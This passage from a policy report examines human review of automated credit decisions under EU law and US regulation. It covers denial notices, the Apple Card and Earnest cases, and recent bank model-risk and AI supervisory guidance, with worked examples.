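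Crootof and colleagues used "resilience" for the role of people who keep a process running when the software fails. Züger and colleagues extend the role to yellow-light cases, in which the software works normally but passes a decision to a person because its result is uncertain. Their study did not test how well staff can keep lending running when the software fails.

Sending uncertain cases to a person is sensible, but a wrong fact can also produce a confident refusal. If the software reads an income of €3,000 as €300, the applicant gets a red light, not a yellow one, and the risk analyst never sees the file. According to HIIG, the institute where most of the study's researchers work, front-desk staff have no decision-making authority when the data look clear, except in unusual cases. The applicant can request a review whatever colour the light was, so she can still have a person check a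 refusal like this one.

### What limits employees' influence

In addition to limits on authority, Züger and colleagues report that many employees did not understand the software. Some called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and even experts sometimes greatly overestimated what it could do. An employee who believes that a simple set of rules has considered all of an applicant's circumstances has less reason to question a refusal.

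Incentives and a bank's attitude to mistakes also matter, because employees who fear punishment for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Front-desk staff and analysts also differed in how they saw their own profession. Most considered human expertise superior, while others thought the software was more objective.

Human discretion did not always help applicants. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a business customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. A researcher reported that one lender refuses even consumer loans to applicants whose files look good if an employee has a bad gut feeling about them. Reviewers with more power can therefore cause wrongful denials as well as correct them.

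The study is good evidence of how lenders organise the work, but only weak evidence of how well people do it. It relies on interviews with 19 experts and has no data on how many files got a yellow light, how often employees overrode a recommendation or whether the borrowers repaid. The interviews show that staff handle cases the software can't, but they don't show that lenders would make more mistakes without those staff. Züger and colleagues acknowledge that people are not always the better solution and recommend comparing such arrangements with full automation.

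### One refused applicant

One banker interviewed described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The software counted him as having no income. A hypothetical applicant in the same position shows how a review under the Directive could work.

He applies online to borrow €8,000 over four years at 7% interest, which would cost about €192 a month. He has €30,000 left from his severance payment, living costs of €1,800 a month and a future pension of €2,100 a month. The form requires his current monthly income, so he enters zero, and the software refuses him within seconds.

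He learns from the refusal notice that the assessment was automated and that he can have a person review it. He asks for an explanation, and the lender replies that it refused him for lack of income. He then sends his severance agreement, a bank statement and a letter from the pension office.

The reviewer can now make a calculation that the software could not. Over ten months, the applicant will need about €19,900 for living costs and loan payments, so he will still have about €10,000 in savings when his pension starts. After that, his income will exceed his costs by about €108 a month. That margin is thin, but the remaining savings make repayment likely. The reviewer approves the loan and records the reasons.

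The review could also fail. If the reviewer can only correct entries in the form, the income field still contains a zero and the software refuses the applicant again. If she has five minutes, she may not read the pension letter. And if her manager allows no exceptions for people without a salary, she may have to refuse him even if she agrees with him. In each case the lender could claim that a person had reviewed the decision.

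If the refusal came from a low SCHUFA score, the lender might struggle to give the explanation the Directive requires because, as the Court of Justice observed, a lender generally does not know how a credit bureau calculated a score. The applicant might have to ask the lender for a review and SCHUFA for an explanation, then return to the lender once SCHUFA had corrected its file, though the Directive does not require the lender to wait for the correction.

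### What the law leaves undefined

The table compares what a reviewer needs with what EU law requires.

| Need | What the law requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The lender must use accurate information on income and expenses, verify it appropriately and keep it | Whether the reviewer must go back to original documents |
| Reasons | The lender must explain the assessment to the applicant | Whether the reviewer must see the factors and weights behind an outside score |
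| Time | The lender must announce a refusal without delay | How soon the review must happen and how long the reviewer should spend on it |
| Authority | The 2018 GDPR guidelines call for power to change the decision, and the AI Act will require authority for those who oversee high-risk systems | Whether a reviewer under the Directive must have that power, or must be someone new to the case |

National rules may fill some of these gaps. BaFin consulted until late October on a regulation about the expertise of staff who assess creditworthiness, but according to Mittelstand Cafe, no final version existed by mid-November. The consumer federation vzbv (2025) asked that German law explicitly require lenders to document the information from each individual assessment. Such a record would help a reviewer, because a general description of the procedure can't show that the software misread one applicant's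 income.

Courts may eventually hold that "human intervention" in the Directive means what the GDPR guidelines describe. This reading is plausible because a review by someone who can't change the result would serve little purpose. By early December 2026, the Directive had applied for only about two weeks, which is too short a time for evidence on how lenders carry out reviews.

Lenders' records could provide that evidence. Suppose applicants request 600 reviews in a year, 5% of those refusals were wrong, and reviewers can recognise half of the mistakes. The reviewers should then reverse about 15 decisions. A lender that reversed none would have good reason to suspect that its reviewers lacked information, time or authority. Article 18 does not require lenders to count or report reversals.

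Article 18 also does not require a lender to look for other people with the same problem. If a fault causes 100 wrongful denials and 2% of refused applicants ask for a review, a reviewer will see about two of the 100 cases. She may correct both without realising that the software is at fault. The new right can help the two who asked, but the other 98 depend on the lender investigating the cause and rerunning the affected files, which Wells Fargo was slow to do.

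### Cost, delay and fraud

Lenders can object that a review costs too much on a small loan. If an employee costs €45 an hour and a review takes 20 minutes, the review costs €15, which could exceed the profit on a €150 purchase in instalments. The total cost depends on how many people ask. Suppose a lender approves 70,000 applications and refuses 30,000. If 2% of those refused request a review, the 600 reviews cost €9,000, or about 13 cents per approved loan. If all 30,000 ask, the reviews cost €450,000, or about €6.40 per approved loan. The objection is therefore weak if requests are rare, but serious for lenders that make very small loans and refuse many applicants.

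Consumer advocates reply that automation created the need for these rights. A legal opinion for vzbv (2024) traces them to the opacity of automated assessment. The Hamburg research institute iff (2026) expects that the new rules, including a stronger focus on ability to repay, could lead to more careful lending and protect people from taking on too much debt. But the right to a review does little to prevent excessive debt, because people who receive a loan they can't afford have no reason to contest the approval. Their protection has to come from the original assessment.

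Delay is a weaker objection, because the Directive does not require a person to take part in every decision. Software can still approve a loan in seconds, and only applicants who request a review have to wait. But a slow review may be worthless to them. Someone who needs a car to start a job on Monday gains little from an approval three weeks later, and a shopper refused credit at an online checkout will probably pay another way or give up. A deadline would help these applicants, but a short one would leave reviewers less time to check documents.

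Fraud is a harder problem. If a lender tells an applicant that another €200 of monthly income would have secured the loan, a dishonest applicant can reapply with a forged payslip. The Directive addresses this by requiring lenders to check information appropriately, where necessary against independently verifiable documents. This should stop crude attempts, but it also makes reviews slower and more expensive.

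A lender may have better grounds for withholding details of how it detects fraud. Under the GDPR's preamble, national law may authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud, but with safeguards that include human intervention. Honest people need those safeguards, as Wells Fargo customers found when the bank froze their accounts. If software flags an applicant for suspected fraud, a reviewer could ask her to confirm her identity or bring original documents without revealing what triggered the flag.

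## Reasons for denial and supervision of credit models in the United States

US law requires lenders to tell a refused applicant why they turned her down, and federal supervisors examine the models that banks use. But she has no general federal right to have a person reconsider the decision, as she would in the European Union. She usually has to find any mistake herself, and whether she can depends largely on how much the lender tells her.

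### What a refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit or worsen the terms of an existing account. As Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must either list the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

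The reasons must be the main factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender can't just cite its internal policies, a low score or the fact that it used a credit report. If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must name it. These duties apply to every lender, whether a loan officer or a machine-learning model made the decision.

The notice can still be very short. According to Cohen, it may list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. So she may not learn how close she came to approval.

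A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a credit report contributed to the refusal. The lender must then name the bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute errors, according to Boston 25 News' *1 in 5 Americans under 45 have settled for a cheaper home*. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete an entry it can't verify.

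An applicant's right to dispute information depends on where the lender got it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history. If a reporting company supplied the record, the applicant can dispute it there, but if her landlord sent it directly to the lender, she has no reporting company to contact.

In a Lexington Law survey of 1,035 US adults, described by Boston 25 News, 52% didn't know that lenders must explain a refusal, and about half of those who had been refused something never saw their credit report. Lexington Law sells credit repair, so it benefits if people worry about errors in their files.

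### One missed payment and two possible notices

The applicant in the first section had an estimated default risk of 11.9%, which exceeded the lender's 10% cut-off because of one missed payment. Suppose the lender tells her only that she has an "insufficient credit profile". That could mean her credit history is too short, she has too few accounts or she owes too much. She might respond by applying for another credit card, which could lower her score. Giving only this reason also probably violates Regulation B, because it does not identify any factor the scorecard used.

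If the notice lists "missed payment on a credit account", the applicant knows what to look for in her credit report. She may find that the missed payment belongs to someone with a similar name. Once the bureau removes it, she can reapply with an estimated risk of 4.7%.

The outcome is different if she did miss the payment because a standing order failed when she changed banks. The entry is correct, so she has nothing to dispute. She now knows what she would like to explain, but federal law doesn't require anyone at the lender to listen.

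A precise reason for denial can also hide a mistake. If software reads an applicant's monthly income of $4,000 as $400, the notice may list "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and she could easily conclude that she earns too little. Regulation B does not require the notice to include the income figure, which would expose the error and cost the lender almost nothing to print.

### How a lender chooses the main reasons

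A scorecard may use 20 factors, and the lender has to decide which were the main reasons for a denial. Regulation B's official commentary accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in this invented example, where higher points mean more risk.

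| Factor | This applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Debt | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Short credit history | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Recent applications | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The scorecard starts at −4.5, so her total is −2.0, which again gives a risk of 11.9%. Missed payments are the first reason under both methods. The lender could truthfully give either her short credit history or her debt as the second reason, depending on whether it compares her with people who narrowly passed or with everyone. A short history suggests that she should wait, while debt suggests that she should pay off her credit card.

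Machine-learning models make it harder to choose which reasons to give for a denial. When the effect of one factor depends on several others, software has to estimate how much each contributed, and different estimation methods can give different answers. An applicant can't tell whether the lender has picked a good method.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB, which writes Regulation B, has issued two circulars on complex models. In the first, from 2022, it rejected the excuse that a model was too complicated to explain. *Circular 2023-03* added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, for example, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason.

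The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The 2023 circular still applied in April 2026, according to RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance templates. The circular only explains Regulation B. If it were withdrawn, the regulation would still require specific and accurate reasons, though lenders would have more room to argue about what "specific" means.

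In November 2025 the CFPB set out to make a larger change, removing the ban on disparate impact discrimination from Regulation B. Brookings' *Credit denial in the age of AI* gives the bureau's earlier definition: a neutral policy that harms a protected group is unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need that the lender cannot reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The OCC had already stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. The CFPB's plan also covered credit programs for disadvantaged groups and lenders that discourage applicants, but left the notice of reasons for denial unchanged.

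Lenders must therefore still explain individual refusals, while federal regulators have become less interested in patterns across groups. Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks* reports that since January 2026, OCC examiners no longer have to assess fair-lending risk at community banks on a recurring schedule.

### Apple Card and the unexplained credit limit

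In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could not explain the difference. Other couples reported similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

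The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Spouses who share their finances can still have very different credit records, for instance if one has only been an authorized user on the other's card. The department did fault the bank and Apple for poor transparency and customer service, which they had since taken steps to improve.

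An adverse action notice would not necessarily have helped these customers. Under Regulation B, an applicant who accepts less credit than she asked for has not received an adverse action, and Apple Card applicants did not ask for a particular limit. Someone approved on poor terms can therefore receive less explanation than someone who is refused.

Better explanations might have prevented some of the suspicion, but they could not have settled whether the bank discriminated. Investigators had to compare the results of many similar applicants to determine that. The finding covers only one lender in one state, for the period up to the first complaints, so it is weak evidence about credit models in general.

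### Earnest and the default rate at an applicant's college

In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its underwriting model for disparate impact. One of the model's inputs was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement ended the case without a court ruling on these claims.

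For example, two graduates with identical finances might each have a total of −3.0 before the model accounts for their colleges. The model then adds 0.1 for each percentage point of the college's default rate. A graduate of a college with a 4% rate ends up at −2.6, an estimated risk of 6.9%. A graduate of a college with a 12% rate ends up at −1.8, an estimated risk of 14.2%, and is refused. If Black students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the model will refuse them more often even though it doesn't use race.

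The refused graduate might receive an accurate notice that lists her college's default rate as a reason for denial, but she would not learn from it who else that factor affects. To find out, Earnest would have had to compare approval rates across groups, then rerun the model without the default rate. If the gap in approval rates narrowed and the predictions stayed almost as accurate, the lender would have a less harmful way to assess risk.

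The state's other main allegation was that Earnest had trained its model on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff. Such training can turn one employee's habit into a rule. If underwriters used to refuse graduates of a certain college on a hunch, a model that learns to copy them will refuse such graduates every time. Adding human judgment would not correct this kind of bias, because the underwriters' own judgment caused it.

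Massachusetts also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. A denial notice should reveal a rule like this, since the lender has to name any single factor that triggers a refusal.

### Errors that a notice can reveal

A denial notice is most useful when the lender has one fact wrong and the applicant knows the right one, and much less useful when the lender has the facts right but makes a mistake in how it uses them.

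| Error | Can the notice reveal it? | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in a credit report | Yes, if the reason is precise and she reads her report | – |
| Misread income | Only if it gives the figure or she suspects a mistake | Audit against payslips |
| True fact with a harmless explanation | It tells her what to explain, but nobody has to listen | Review by a person |
| Badly estimated weight | No | Test loans |
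| Factor that disadvantages a group | Rarely | Comparison of similar applicants |
| Low limit or high rate on credit she accepted | Usually no notice of reasons | Audit of prices and limits |
| Loan that she can't afford | No notice | Repayment records |

The lender can learn more from its notices than any applicant can. In the first section's example, a misread income field raised refusals from 300 to 400 per 1,000 applicants. Suppose "insufficient income" was the main reason for 60 of the original 300 refusals and for all 100 of the added ones. Its share would rise from 20% to 40%. That is much easier to notice than a fall in the approval rate from 70% to 60%, and it points to the field that needs checking. Tracking this share over time would not expose a fault that had been there from the start.

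### The 2026 guidance on bank models

Bank supervisors check models by looking at how the bank manages them. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on this, which dated from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), advises banks to test a model before using it, compare its predictions with what happened, watch for deterioration and let independent experts with enough standing challenge it. The principles also apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

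The guidance is not binding. According to the Federal Reserve, banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, though they may still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover nonbank lenders such as Earnest, but they must still obey Regulation B.

SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences more broadly. Its examples are problems for the bank, such as losses and errors in financial statements, and it does not mention applicants or fair lending. In the first section's example, a fault caused 95 people to be wrongly refused and cost the lender $20,000 in profit. If each of them paid $1,200 more to borrow elsewhere, they lost $114,000 in total. A bank that ranks its models by its own exposure could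 reasonably treat this fault as minor.

Comparing predictions with real outcomes, as the guidance recommends, would not reveal wrongful denials unless the bank also made test loans or audited refusals.

The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It probably would not cover an error like the one in Wells Fargo's fee calculation. The exclusion sensibly spares statisticians from validating every spreadsheet, but someone still has to test the excluded tools.

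In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had covered human overrides and the fair-lending problems they can cause. SR 26-2 does not mention overrides, but it does note that expert judgment built into a model needs testing against outcomes. A bank could apply the same principle to its reviewers.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

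SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents. An American Banker column, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that this left bankers to work out the hardest questions alone. Even so, Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that supervisors now ask about AI governance, suppliers and ways of shutting systems down in routine examinations.

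In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, so an ordinary scorecard still comes under SR 26-2. It creates no new duties, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves.

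The framework focuses more on customers than SR 26-2 does. It sorts uses of AI by the harm they could cause rather than by how advanced they are. Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The tier depends partly on whether the bank can trace a decision to reasons good enough for an adverse action notice. After a failure, the framework suggests that a bank identify everyone affected, a step that took Wells Fargo years, then assess the harm to each person and have someone independent confirm that it has remedied the harm.

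The OCC's framework also describes human review in unusual detail. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system does, and clicking a button may not count. European data protection authorities ask for something similar, but an American applicant can't invoke the OCC's standard. If a bank's reviewer has no authority, the examiner may raise the matter with the bank, but the applicant gains no right to a better review.

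Examiners could still hold banks to these suggestions. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks to keep records of approvals and interventions, because they may have to show that their oversight works. An examiner could use such records to see whether reviewers ever change a decision, but not whether the changes were right.

### Better Markets' criticism and Barr's warning

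Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's AI guidance for banks leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group says the guidance does not address the danger that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, does not hold boards and senior managers ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

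The first complaint is partly unfair, since the framework covers whether a bank can explain a refusal, and Regulation B already requires the explanation. But an explained refusal can still be wrong, and examiners can enforce little in a framework made up of suggestions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives some support to the other two complaints. It reports that boards and senior managers "may" assign responsibility for AI and "may" set an appetite for AI risk, although elsewhere in the framework its guidance to examiners is that banks should not have to define a separate AI risk appetite.

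In a speech on 16 November that was mainly about financial stability, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said regulators need to reduce the risk that AI "reinforces biases in consumer lending", according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He added that developers struggle to make their models explainable and precise. The Fed published the speech as *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). PYMNTS reports that the Fed also warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for characteristics lenders are not allowed to use. The college default rate in the Earnest case is the same kind of problem.

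Barr's speech did not change any rule, and the Fed's leaders do not all agree. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulator, said in July that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman*.

### Proposals for stronger duties

Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, along with independent audits of lending models. Refused applicants can already get reasons, so the explanation would add most for people like the Apple Card customers, if "adverse" covered low limits and high rates. Audits would do more, because they could find biased factors and badly estimated weights that applicants can't see. In 2026 Consumer Reports also made proposals on redress and human review. A right to review would help the woman whose standing order failed if the reviewer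 could act on her explanation.

Lenders have a reasonable case against new duties. Credit law already applies in full whatever technology they use, so some new rules would repeat old ones. Audit costs would fall hardest on small lenders, which might respond by buying a model from a large supplier, making lenders' mistakes more alike. If new duties delay better models, some people with thin credit files will wait longer for loans. Human reviewers can also make decisions worse, as many did in the experiments.

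These objections are stronger against compulsory review of every decision than against review on request. A lender could limit the cost by letting software confirm simple corrections and sending only disputed explanations to a person. The objections are also weaker against testing for bias, which mostly requires a lender to analyse records it already has. However, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race outside mortgage lending, so they must estimate it for these tests.

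States may act first. Colorado has adopted AI rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Borrowers can also suffer serious harm at these later stages, as Wells Fargo's customers did.
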